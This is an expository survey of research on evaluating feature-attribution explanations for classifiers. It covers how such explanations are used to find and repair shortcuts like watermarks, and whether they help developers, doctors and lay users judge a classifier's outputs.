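In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Sara Hooker and colleagues remove from every image the pixels ranked highest by an explanation, train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy. Retraining makes the network familiar with images that have missing pixels, so a fall in accuracy means that the removed pixels carried information. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the removed pixels were uninformative or the remaining ones carry the same information.

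Testing an explanation by removing the variables it names and retraining the classifier has a serious weakness. If low debt and a guarantor always go together, an explanation that correctly names debt fails the test, because the retrained classifier can use the guarantor instead. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that retraining tests new models, and so indicates which features matter in the data set more than what the original classifier did.

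Retraining also favours blurry maps. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing pixels selected with integrated gradients did not lower accuracy on small photographs until 70% of the pixels were gone. Methods with smooth maps did much better. When the researchers smoothed the map from their own method, its result matched the best. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) confirms that the bias persists.

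Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that takes less work in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A network's weights contain what it has learned, so an explanation that stays the same when the weights change can't be about what it has learned. For f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), which changes with the weights. The test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and compares the saliency maps before and after. A second version trains a network on shuffled labels. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, two methods that had done well on other measures, do not depend on the weights or the training data.

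*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the test's result depends on the task. It uses images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these images, because it highlighted the object that determined the label for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random network. Passing means little, though, since a method that just listed the network's weights in a scrambled order would also pass.

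### Predicting the output for a changed input

People often want an explanation so that they can predict what the classifier would do with a different input. One can therefore test an explanation by using it to predict the output for a changed input, then running the classifier on that input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of methods cannot be relied on to pass this test.

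The family consists of methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single variables, each variable gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

The theorem has two conditions:

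- The variable can vary continuously around the observation, unlike the lender's yes/no inputs, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The possible models are flexible enough to behave in any given way near the observation and to continue in straight pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size are.

Under these conditions, no rule for reading the attribution is guaranteed to do better than random guessing at telling whether the output rises or falls as the variable increases near the observation. The same is true for any other two ways the output might respond to the variable there.

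An example with one variable shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the observation 2, and compare two models:

- f(x) = x/2
- g(x) = 2x up to x = 1, and 3 − x from there on.

Both f and g return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the observation, so every complete method attributes 1 to x in both. But raising x slightly above 2 raises f and lowers g. The attribution reflects the difference in output between two distant points, but the user asked about the slope at the observation.

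This is a worst-case result, and explanations might be more reliable for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. They changed one variable at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested whether each explanation method could tell if raising or lowering the variable would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the variable. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did on images.

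The theorem leaves a good deal standing. An attribution is still correct about the difference from the baseline. The gradient reliably detects whether the output responds to a small enough change, and all the common methods are right about linear models. Users can also skip the explanation and run the classifier repeatedly. To find out whether a variable affects the output, they can try n random values, which never gives a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability of at least

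1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

where δ is how far the variable may move, ε is the smallest change in the output that counts, and L is the steepest slope the model can have. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five runs are enough for 92%. For ten variables that move together, such as the pixels of a watermark, it takes about 20,000 runs to exceed 90%.

### How much do methods disagree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Almost always, 22 of them applied several methods to the same output, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. It bothered them when methods gave different top variables, orderings or signs, but not when they gave different numbers, which they regarded as incomparable.

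Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. For a network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the seven variables in partly opposite orders for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 over large patches, while integrated gradients and a smoothed version of the gradient had a correlation of 0.001 over single pixels.

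The researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the practitioners relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or admitted they had no way to decide.

Much of the conflict comes from the differences in definition described earlier. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reproduces the conflict on the COMPAS data and attributes it mainly to these differences. *GRANITE* (2026) looks for regions of the data where it makes no difference how a method fills in absent variables or treats joint effects.

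Some of the conflict would remain even with one perfect method, because equally accurate classifiers can rely on different variables, as the lender's two short rules did. If the lender retrains and happens to get the other rule, a faithful ranking of the variables must change. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once be faithful to each model, stay the same across equally good models, and order every pair of variables.

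### Benchmarks with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building data for which they know the right explanation. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) use artificial birds made of six parts. The training images include birds with parts missing, so removing a wing doesn't produce a strange input. A part's true importance is the change in the network's score when it is removed. They also turn the birds' outlines into series of numbers and build a separate table with three variables.

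The similarity between explanation and truth, where 1 is a perfect match, was:

| Method | Bird silhouettes | Outlines as series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | not tested | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | not tested | 0.64 |
| SHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| RISE (random masks) | 0.34 | 0.52 | not tested |

No method did well throughout, and their ranking depends on the measure. LIME came last on silhouettes here, but it came first, with 0.93, on a measure of how well a map separates important regions from others. The gradient scored 0.50 there, which is chance level.

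The gradient's 0.98 on the table shows that gradients predict tiny changes, as Bilodeau and colleagues proved, but not that they are better explanations in general. That test defines a variable's true importance as the change in the output when the variable falls by a hundredth of its range, which is almost the definition of a gradient. *XAI-Units* (2025), which uses small networks built by hand, has a similar problem because its correct attributions depend on a chosen baseline.

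Results on real models are also discouraging. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's attributions for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of adjusting those features. The sizes of the attributions and effects had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28, and SHAP did not significantly predict the direction of the effects. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, checked whether different faithfulness tests rank explanation methods similarly. Some tests had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with one another, but two did not correlate with any other test.

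### Tested and proved explanations

All these tests run the classifier on a sample of altered inputs and summarise the results. A prover establishes a sufficient reason for every input in a stated region, so its result doesn't depend on how values are filled in, which inputs are sampled or how similarity is measured. B's sufficient reasons score 0 for comprehensiveness, but this doesn't refute them, because that test checks whether changing the values would reverse the decision, and a sufficient reason doesn't imply that it would.

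A proof is equally narrow, because it can establish that certain pixels guarantee a class, but not how much each one counted or whether a person would find them relevant. For large networks it can also take hours, so most explanations in use have at best passed a test. Someone who relies on such a test should at least repeat it with different values in place of the removed pixels. If the better explanation then becomes the worse one, the result depends on the choice of those values.

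## How do developers use the answers to find what to fix?

An explanation doesn't have to be perfect to be useful to a developer. If it suggests a possible fault, the developer can confirm the fault by other means, for instance by correcting a record or retraining the classifier. The search usually starts with a wrong output. Suppose applicant A borrows the money elsewhere and repays it on time, so the lender's rejection was a mistake. These are the usual causes:

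| Cause | Question that exposes it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input value | Which values guaranteed the class, and which changes would reverse it? | Correct the value and run the classifier again |
| Badly placed threshold | How close was the score to the threshold, and what happened to other cases with similar scores? | Move the threshold |
| Wrong labels in the training data | Which training cases pushed the classifier towards this output? | Correct the labels and retrain |
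| Missing cases | Did the training data include similar cases with the right class? | Collect or generate such cases and retrain |
| Shortcut | Which patterns does the classifier use, and does its accuracy fall where they no longer go with the class? | Break the link in the data, or make the classifier ignore the pattern |

The input values are the easiest thing to check, and contrastive explanations show which ones to check. A's contrastive explanations are {D} and {G}, so a wrong entry for debt or for the guarantor could explain the rejection, but a wrong entry for income alone could not. B's are {I, D} and {I, G}, so at least two entries, including income, would have to be wrong to explain B's rejection.

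To check the threshold, the developer needs the scores and outcomes of many cases. If most applicants who scored just below the threshold would have repaid, the lender may want to lower it. But a lender rarely learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it may have little evidence about this group. Moving the threshold also can't help if good and bad applicants have the same scores, because it would only exchange one kind of error for the other.

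The other three causes lie in the training data. Past applicants like A may have repaid, but a clerk recorded them as defaulters. The lender may never have had applicants like A. Or one branch may have recorded nearly every debt as high and also made many bad loans, so that "high debt" mostly identified the branch. It is also possible that there is no error and that some people with A's three values repay while others don't, in which case the lender needs another input variable to tell them apart.

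### Searching the training data

With thousands or millions of training cases, a developer needs a way to find the few that matter for a particular error. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, score each training image by comparing two gradients:

influence = cos( ∇L(training image), ∇L(misclassified image) ).

L is the error that training tries to reduce, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the network's parameters. If the influence is positive, one more training step on the training image would also reduce the error on the misclassified image, while a negative influence means the step would increase it. The developer sorts the training images by influence and starts with the most negative ones. The method then computes how much each pixel of a training image affects that image's influence and produces a heatmap of the training image instead of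 the misclassified one.

A small example shows how much can depend on one case. The true rule is y = x₁ + x₂, but x₂ is 0 in every training case except one, which is (0, c). A linear model with a penalty λ on large weights then predicts

t · c² / (c² + λ)

for a new case (0, t), and the whole prediction comes from the second variable of that one training case. If its label were wrong, every prediction that depends on x₂ would be wrong too. Without the case, the model would ignore x₂ completely.

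In one test on photographs, a network classified a sheep as a dog. The two most harmful training images were of a dalmatian that looked similar to the sheep and of a dog together with a sheep. The heatmaps highlighted the dogs. The dalmatian is a good example of a dog, so deleting it would be the wrong fix. Adding more images of sheep that look like the misclassified one seems more promising.

Bacha and George also built a shortcut into a classifier for sheep and cows by putting a red square in the corner of the training images of sheep. The network learned to rely on the square and often classified sheep without one as cows. When applied to such an error, Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, mostly highlighted the sheep. It could not highlight the square because the image didn't contain one. The heatmap of the most influential training image did highlight the square. Methods that only mark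 parts of the misclassified image therefore cannot show that an error was caused by a missing shortcut.

Bacha and George checked the heatmaps by keeping only the highest-ranked pixels of a training image, filling in the rest with an average colour, and training the network on the result for one step. Over 1,000 pairs of images, keeping the top 20% of pixels reduced the error on the other image in the pair by 0.08 on average, while keeping a random 20% increased it by 0.08. The advantage was no longer statistically significant when they kept 70%.

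Influence functions, an older way of estimating what would happen if a training case counted for more, were less successful. They often gave the highest scores to outliers and mislabelled cases, and the same cases came up for many different outputs. This makes them poor explanations of a single output, but a developer looking for wrong labels may find the highest-scoring cases useful.

### The husky in the snow and the watermarked horse

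The best-known evidence that explanations expose shortcuts comes from the original work on LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed some of its outputs to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning, and asked whether they would trust it in the real world and how they thought it worked. The students then saw the same images with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, and answered the questions again. The results, which Stumpf reproduces in *Explainable AI*, a set of lecture slides, were:

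| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the test was easy. Nearly half the students had thought of the snow without any help. They also judged only a bad classifier, so the result does not show whether explanations would have made them distrust a good one too.

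In the other famous case, nobody planted the shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that an image classifier was recognising horses by a photographer's watermark, which was more common on pictures of horses than on other pictures. They made their heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation. Because thousands of heatmaps are too many to inspect one by one, they also developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps together. A developer can then check a few examples from each group to see whether the classifier is recognising horses in a sensible way.

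Snow and watermarks are easy to see, and most people know that they have nothing to do with the animal. Adebayo and colleagues, who proposed the test with random weights, studied less obvious faults. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), they found that attributions could reveal a network's reliance on the background but did not reliably identify mislabelled training examples. People who had to spot defective networks relied mostly on the outputs, not the attributions. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), they found that explanations helped little when the user did not know which shortcut to look for, especially if the shortcut was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some attributions also pointed to shortcuts that the network did not use.

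Clark, Oliveira and colleagues examined this last problem in *Feature salience*, using the watermark example itself. They took 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs and made three versions of the data. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each did, so the watermark contained no information about the class. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each version and tested them on all three. The average AUC, here the chance that a network ranks a dog above a cat, was:

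| Training data | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Watermarks on half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Only the networks in the first row had learned the shortcut, and their accuracy fell when the watermark was no longer correlated with the class. If heatmaps show what a network has learned, the watermark should stand out much more in the heatmaps for these networks than in those for the others.

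Clark and colleagues applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients, a version of SHAP and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, to networks trained on images with and without watermarks. They divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. This ratio was around 2 for images with a watermark and around 1 for the same images without it, whichever data the network had learned from. Whether the image had a watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio. Whether the watermark had been linked to the class in training, as opposed to being equally common in both classes, explained only 2% or 3%. The watermark's importance was highest in networks trained without any watermarks.

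An edge-detection filter that uses no network also highlighted the watermark, and so did the brightness of the pixels. When the researchers reversed the colour code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, three of the five methods generally gave the watermarked area less importance than before, although the pictures looked the same. This is expected for integrated gradients, because with a baseline of zero it tends to give more credit to pixels with high values.

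The study was limited to one type of network and the methods' default settings. Clark and colleagues also ignored the sign of each attribution, so their measure can't distinguish a watermark that pushed the output towards "dog" from one that pushed it towards "cat". And they did not measure how much importance the animals themselves received. But a developer who looks at such a heatmap usually sees only that the watermark is highlighted, and would draw the same conclusion whether or not the network had learned the shortcut.

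The shortcut is far clearer in the table of AUCs than in the heatmaps. Anyone who suspects a particular pattern can run the same kind of test by adding the pattern to some images and removing it from others. A heatmap can still suggest what to test, as the horse classifier shows, but it is not enough reason on its own to start a repair.

### Three ways to repair a shortcut

The simplest repair is to remove the pattern from the data and retrain. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, recommend this for known shortcuts. It works for a watermark in a corner, but not if the shortcut is the size of the object or runs through the whole image.

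Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several repairs for such cases, three of which use explanations. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation uses the classifier's own counterfactuals to produce the missing training cases:

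1. For each image, a program generates a similar, realistic image that the classifier puts in the other class.
2. A teacher who knows the task decides whether the true class has changed.
3. If it hasn't, the program adds the altered image to the training data with the original label.
4. The developer trains the classifier further on the enlarged data.

For example, suppose a classifier for smiling faces has learned that smiling people usually have a bold watermark on their pictures. The program can change the classifier's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" by making the watermark bolder. The teacher sees that the person still isn't smiling, so the picture goes into the training data as a face with a bold watermark and no smile, a combination that was rare in that data before.

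The second repair, projection, changes the network's internal representation of an image, which is the list of numbers a that one of its layers computes. The developer first compares images of the same class with and without the shortcut, to find the direction v in which their representations differ. The network then replaces the part of a that lies along v with its average value for images without the shortcut:

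a′ = a − (v·a)v + (v·z)v,

where v has length 1 and z is the average representation of the images without the shortcut. If v = (0, 1), a = (3, 5) and z = (2, 1), the result is (3, 1). Every image now has a 1 in second place, so the later layers can't use that number to tell the classes apart. If v also contains some information about the real difference between the classes, projection removes that too.

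The third repair leaves the representation alone and trains the network further with a penalty:

loss = classification error + λ · (v·∇f)².

Here ∇f is the gradient of the score with respect to a. The penalty is large if a small step in the direction of the shortcut changes the score, and λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to accuracy.

Delzer and Bender compared these methods with two that need no explanations. Both use groups defined by a combination of class and shortcut, such as smiling faces with a faint watermark. One retrains only the network's last layer, on a small set with equal numbers from each group. The other trains the whole network but gives more weight to groups with large errors.

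The researchers deliberately made the task hard. Most of their data sets had only 800 training images, with 8 in each rare group. In the "two-sided" versions, the shortcut matched the class in 98% of the images. In the "one-sided" versions, this was true for only one class, and the other class was evenly split. A fifth data set, of ovarian follicles, had a natural shortcut, because mature follicles are usually larger.

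Ordinary accuracy hides this kind of fault. One unrepaired network, which had to judge the brightness of a small square, was right on 97.5% of the validation images, because the background brightness nearly always gave the answer away. Its average accuracy over the four groups in the test data was 51.1%, about what guessing would achieve. The table shows this group average, in percent, for each repair:

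| Task (shortcut) | Unrepaired | Last layer | Group weights | Projection | Penalty | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, two-sided | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Square, one-sided | 68.1 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| Smile (watermark), two-sided | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Smile (watermark), one-sided | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
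| Blond hair (gender), two-sided | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Blond hair (gender), one-sided | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| Tumour (hospital's colour tint), two-sided | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Tumour (hospital's colour tint), one-sided | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Follicle maturity (size) | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |
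| Mean | 64.7 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 78.9 | 84.1 |

The repairs based on explanations did better overall, and counterfactuals did best on six of the nine data sets. But a repaired network can do well on average and still do badly on one group. On smiling faces with the two-sided watermark, the network repaired with counterfactuals still misclassified about half of its worst group.

The comparison also favours counterfactuals somewhat. The teacher in the experiments was a second network, not a person, and it had learned from balanced data without the shortcut. Few developers have such data, and those who do could train on it directly, though an expert could take the teacher's place. Retraining the last layer had to reuse images that the network already classified almost perfectly, so it could learn little from them. Bender also helped invent the counterfactual method.

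On the one-sided tumour data, counterfactuals did not help, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42% to 36%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why. The altered tissue images looked plausible to them, but they lacked the medical knowledge to judge whether the changes made sense.

### Who sorts the cases into groups?

All the repairs in the table except counterfactuals require knowing which training images contain the shortcut. The results above depend on correct labels for these images. Delzer and Bender also tried to get the labels from SpRAy, the method that groups similar heatmaps, and found it unreliable.

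SpRAy worked well for background brightness, but the researchers could not get usable labels for four of the nine data sets. On one set of smiling faces, SpRAy put 30 images in a group that really had 10, and only 20% of the 30 had the right label. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers had to draw the groups by hand on a map of the heatmaps. A developer dealing with an unknown shortcut would not know what to look for, as the researchers did.

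Some of the wrong groups may reflect further shortcuts that nobody had planned. In the tumour data, SpRAy separated images with a black bar, which by chance appeared only in images of healthy tissue. In the hair data, it often grouped faces by background colour. The study did not test whether the networks used the bar or the background colour.

Bad labels can make a repair harmful. With SpRAy's labels, the penalty method reached only 68.8% on the follicles, compared with 72.5% for the unrepaired network. Noisy labels also affect the choice among repaired networks. Developers usually try many settings and keep the one that does best on validation data, but most of the validation sets had only two images from each rare group, so a network could be chosen because it got both right by luck. Developers should therefore collect more examples of the rare groups before attempting such a repair, at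 least so they can tell whether it worked.

### Teaching the right reason

Penalties can also act directly on attributions. An expert marks the part of the image that matters, and training penalises the network for giving importance to anything else:

loss = classification error + λ · ‖attribution − expert's marking‖.

Tao and Shokri argue that this often does no better than ordinary training, for two reasons. First, attributions may not reflect what the network uses, as the watermark study showed. Second, the two terms can pull the parameters in opposite directions, so the network learns slowly or gets stuck.

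Their alternative switches between two training steps. One reduces the classification error as usual, and the other adjusts an extra layer so that the network's features for the complete image become more like its features for the marked part alone. They trained networks on drawings of foxes, which had triangular heads, and cats, which had round ones, then tested them on plain triangles and circles to see whether they had learned the head shape. With 100 training images, half foxes and half cats, ordinary training scored 62%, the penalty on attributions 61% and the new method 81%. With 1,000 images, the scores were 85%, 82% and 92%. But when only a tenth of the 1,000 images showed foxes, the new method had no advantage.

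The penalty in Delzer and Bender's study did much better than this one, perhaps because it acts on a direction the developer found inside the network rather than depending on a heatmap of pixels. The tasks differ too much to be sure of the reason.

### Removing a concept is not enough

Some image classifiers are easier to correct because they work in two steps. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image on concepts that people can understand, such as "hooked beak" or "beach", and then computes the class from those scores. If the model relies on "beach" to recognise waterbirds, an expert can delete that concept.

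Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, had six people do this for two models that distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. One model used 10 to 30 concepts described in words, and the other used 100 to 200 concepts represented by pieces of images. The accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background was:

| | Concepts in words | Concepts as image pieces |
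|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8% | 71.9% |
| Unwanted concepts removed | 13.9% | 74.4% |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 33.2% | 72.5% |
| Removed, then their method (CBDebug) | 51.9% | 79.4% |

On its own, removing the shortcut concepts nearly halved the first model's worst-group accuracy, probably because the model had few other useful concepts to rely on. Ordinary retraining brought the shortcut back. In one example, the model lost concepts such as "beach" and "harbor" but began to rely on "water" and "bamboo".

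CBDebug uses the deleted concepts to decide which training images should count for more. It makes a copy of the data in which it shuffles the class labels, so that backgrounds no longer go with classes. A small classifier then estimates the probability p that an image's concept scores and label come from the shuffled copy, and the image gets the weight

p / (1 − p).

A waterbird on a beach is typical of the original data, so it might have p = 0.2 and a weight of 0.25. A waterbird in a bamboo forest might have p = 0.8 and a weight of 4. CBDebug also mixes pictures of the unwanted concepts into some training images, mainly those with low weights, without changing their labels.

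The first model's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points over the six sessions. The weights alone, at 55.6%, did slightly better than the full method, but both did far better than removal alone. Deleting a concept stops the model from using it, but using a substitute can still improve the model's fit to the training data.

### How good are people's corrections?

Many of these repairs depend on a person who can see what is wrong with an explanation. Stumpf summarises a 2015 study she co-authored that tested this with 77 people. They had 30 minutes to improve a naive Bayes classifier that sorted messages about hockey and baseball. One group saw explanations and could correct them, while the other could mainly label more messages. The first group's classifiers were 85% accurate, compared with 77% for the second group's, and its members gave feedback on 47 messages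 instead of 182. They also understood the classifier better. Since they had both explanations and more ways to give feedback, the study can't show how much each contributed.

People's corrections may also depend on which explanations they see first. Someone who starts with many good explanations may trust the model too much and overlook later mistakes. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) tested for this effect in two experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs in which a box supposedly showed where a model had found a face, and had six seconds to accept the box or move it. The model did not exist, so the researchers could choose when the mistakes appeared.

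In the first experiment, the boxes were right 60% of the time for everyone, but some participants saw most of the mistakes at the start and others saw most of them at the end. The order had only a small effect on how far people agreed with the model, and only small, inconsistent effects on the quality of their corrections, which was generally good. In the second experiment, participants believed the model had been updated between two sessions, and the order again mattered little. Developers can therefore worry less about the order in which they show the cases. But almost anyone can find a face, even in a blurred photograph, so this may not hold for tasks that need an expert, such as a pathologist judging an altered image of a tumour.

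## Do explanations help end users judge an output?

Unlike developers, loan officers and doctors usually can't retrain a classifier to check a suspicion. They see one output, have little time and must decide whether to follow it. Designers often assume that an explanation will help, but "help" can mean at least four things:

- The user understands the classifier better and can predict what it will return for other cases.
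- The user trusts it more.
- The user's own decisions are right more often.
- The user relies on it appropriately, which means following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

A loan officer who has memorised the lender's rule understands the classifier perfectly but still doesn't know whether applicant A would repay. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, write that people may trust a system without assessing its advice, or have to rely on one they distrust.

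Simple arithmetic connects accuracy with reliance. Suppose the classifier is right in a share a of cases. The user follows a share r of its right outputs and replaces a share c of its wrong outputs with the right answer. Then

share of right decisions = a · r + (1 − a) · c.

If the classifier is right 80% of the time, a user who always follows it is also right 80% of the time. A user who follows 90% of the right outputs and corrects 40% of the wrong ones is also right 80% of the time (72% + 8%), but has told some right outputs from wrong ones. Researchers call following wrong outputs over-reliance and rejecting right ones under-reliance.

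Raees and Papangelis found only 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, 20 of them with novices. Explanations and other aids improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

### Do people understand the classifier better?

Explanations get their best results in studies that measure users' understanding. Brian Lim and Anind Dey had collected users' questions about context-aware applications. With Daniel Avrahami, they tested answers to such questions on more than 200 people in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009). Answers to "why?" improved participants' understanding of the system and their trust in it, and answers to "why not?" improved both less. A rejected applicant who wants to know what to change may still need the "why not" answer.

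Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, tested whether it helps to let people choose their questions. They recruited 200 lay users and trained a classifier to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The experiment had three stages:

1. Participants guessed the income class of ten people without seeing any outputs.
2. They studied ten similar people with the classifier's outputs and explanations. After each one, they predicted the output for a slightly altered version of that person.
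3. They returned to the first ten people and predicted what the classifier would return for each.

One group received all the explanations in a report. The other group clicked on preset questions, such as which variables mattered most or what would happen if one variable changed, and read the answers in a chat window. The two groups did about equally well in the first stage, but the group that chose its questions did better in the last stage (p = 0.004).

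The participants did not notice this advantage, as both groups reported similar understanding and confidence. People who asked more questions about single variables tended to understand the classifier better (a correlation of 0.51). Yet even the highest scorers rated the answers about changing one variable as the least useful. People's opinions of an explanation therefore seem to be a poor guide to what they learned from it.

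Mindlin and colleagues analysed only 107 of the 200 participants, after excluding people who rushed, did not finish or failed attention checks, so the result may not hold for less careful users. Both groups saw explanations, so the experiment shows that one way of presenting them is better than another, but it did not test whether either is better than the outputs alone. Predicting the classifier's outputs is also different from predicting incomes, because someone who predicts the classifier perfectly will also predict its mistakes.

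### The output does most of the work

An explanation normally comes with an output, and the output alone may improve people's decisions. A study that compares people who get both with people who get neither can't show which of the two helped. To isolate the explanation's effect, a study should compare people who get both with people who get only the same output.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) makes both comparisons in a meta-analysis, pooling the results of 33 studies of classification tasks from 27 articles. The effect size is the difference between the groups' average accuracy, divided by the spread of individual results.

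| People with output and explanation, compared with | Participants | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with no support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| People with the output alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If the results follow a normal curve, an effect of 0.52 means the average person with support does better than about 70% of people without it. An effect of 0.09 lowers that to about 54%, and no effect would make it 50%.

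Even the 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which is greater if, for example, the paper does not report how people were assigned to groups. The added effect of explanations was 0.05 in low-risk studies (too small to distinguish from zero), 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Only four studies were high-risk, so the 0.28 is uncertain. Without them, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero. Haag's earlier analysis of 14 papers, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (2024), also found an effect of 0.09, so adding newer studies did not change the estimate.

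The type of explanation made no clear difference. The effect was 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could help or harm somewhat.

Haag suspects that results vary because explanations help only when they suit the task. But most of the variation in the comparison with the output alone came from five results, and the others agreed fairly closely on an effect of 0.10. Explanations therefore probably add little in most of the settings researchers have tested, with a few exceptions.

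Counterfactuals had better results in an experiment on loan applications. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people decide on eight applications with no help, with a classifier's output, or with the output and one of four types of explanation. Attributions did not make people more accurate than the other kinds of help. Counterfactuals improved accuracy, although people found them harder to understand. They made people follow the classifier more when it was right, which raises r in the formula above. This is useful, but it is not evidence that counterfactuals help people catch the classifier's mistakes.

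### What happens when the users are doctors?

Explanations added little to the accuracy of neurosurgeons, who as experts might be expected to get more out of them than novices do. In *Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on 25 MRI scans each. The doctors were right on 82.5% of the scans unaided, 87.7% with the classifier's output and 88.5% when they also had an explanation. The explanation added 0.8 percentage points, or one more correct scan for every five doctors. The classifier's accuracy was 88.0%, so the doctors did about as well with its help as they could have expected to do by always following it.

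The explanations were heatmaps from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Jin and colleagues had chosen this method from 16 candidates by testing how faithfully each one described the classifier, so switching to a more faithful method is not an obvious way to improve the result. A heatmap shows which parts of the scan affected the score, but a neurosurgeon still has to work out whether those parts indicate a high-grade tumour.

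In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) used explanations closer to a doctor's own reasoning. Their classifier distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles, names a visual characteristic that dermatologists use to tell them apart, and marks where on the skin it appears. The average accuracy of 76 dermatologists, with melanomas and moles counting equally, was 79.9% with the classifier's output alone and 82.7% with explanations added (p = 0.013). With explanations, 34 of them did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

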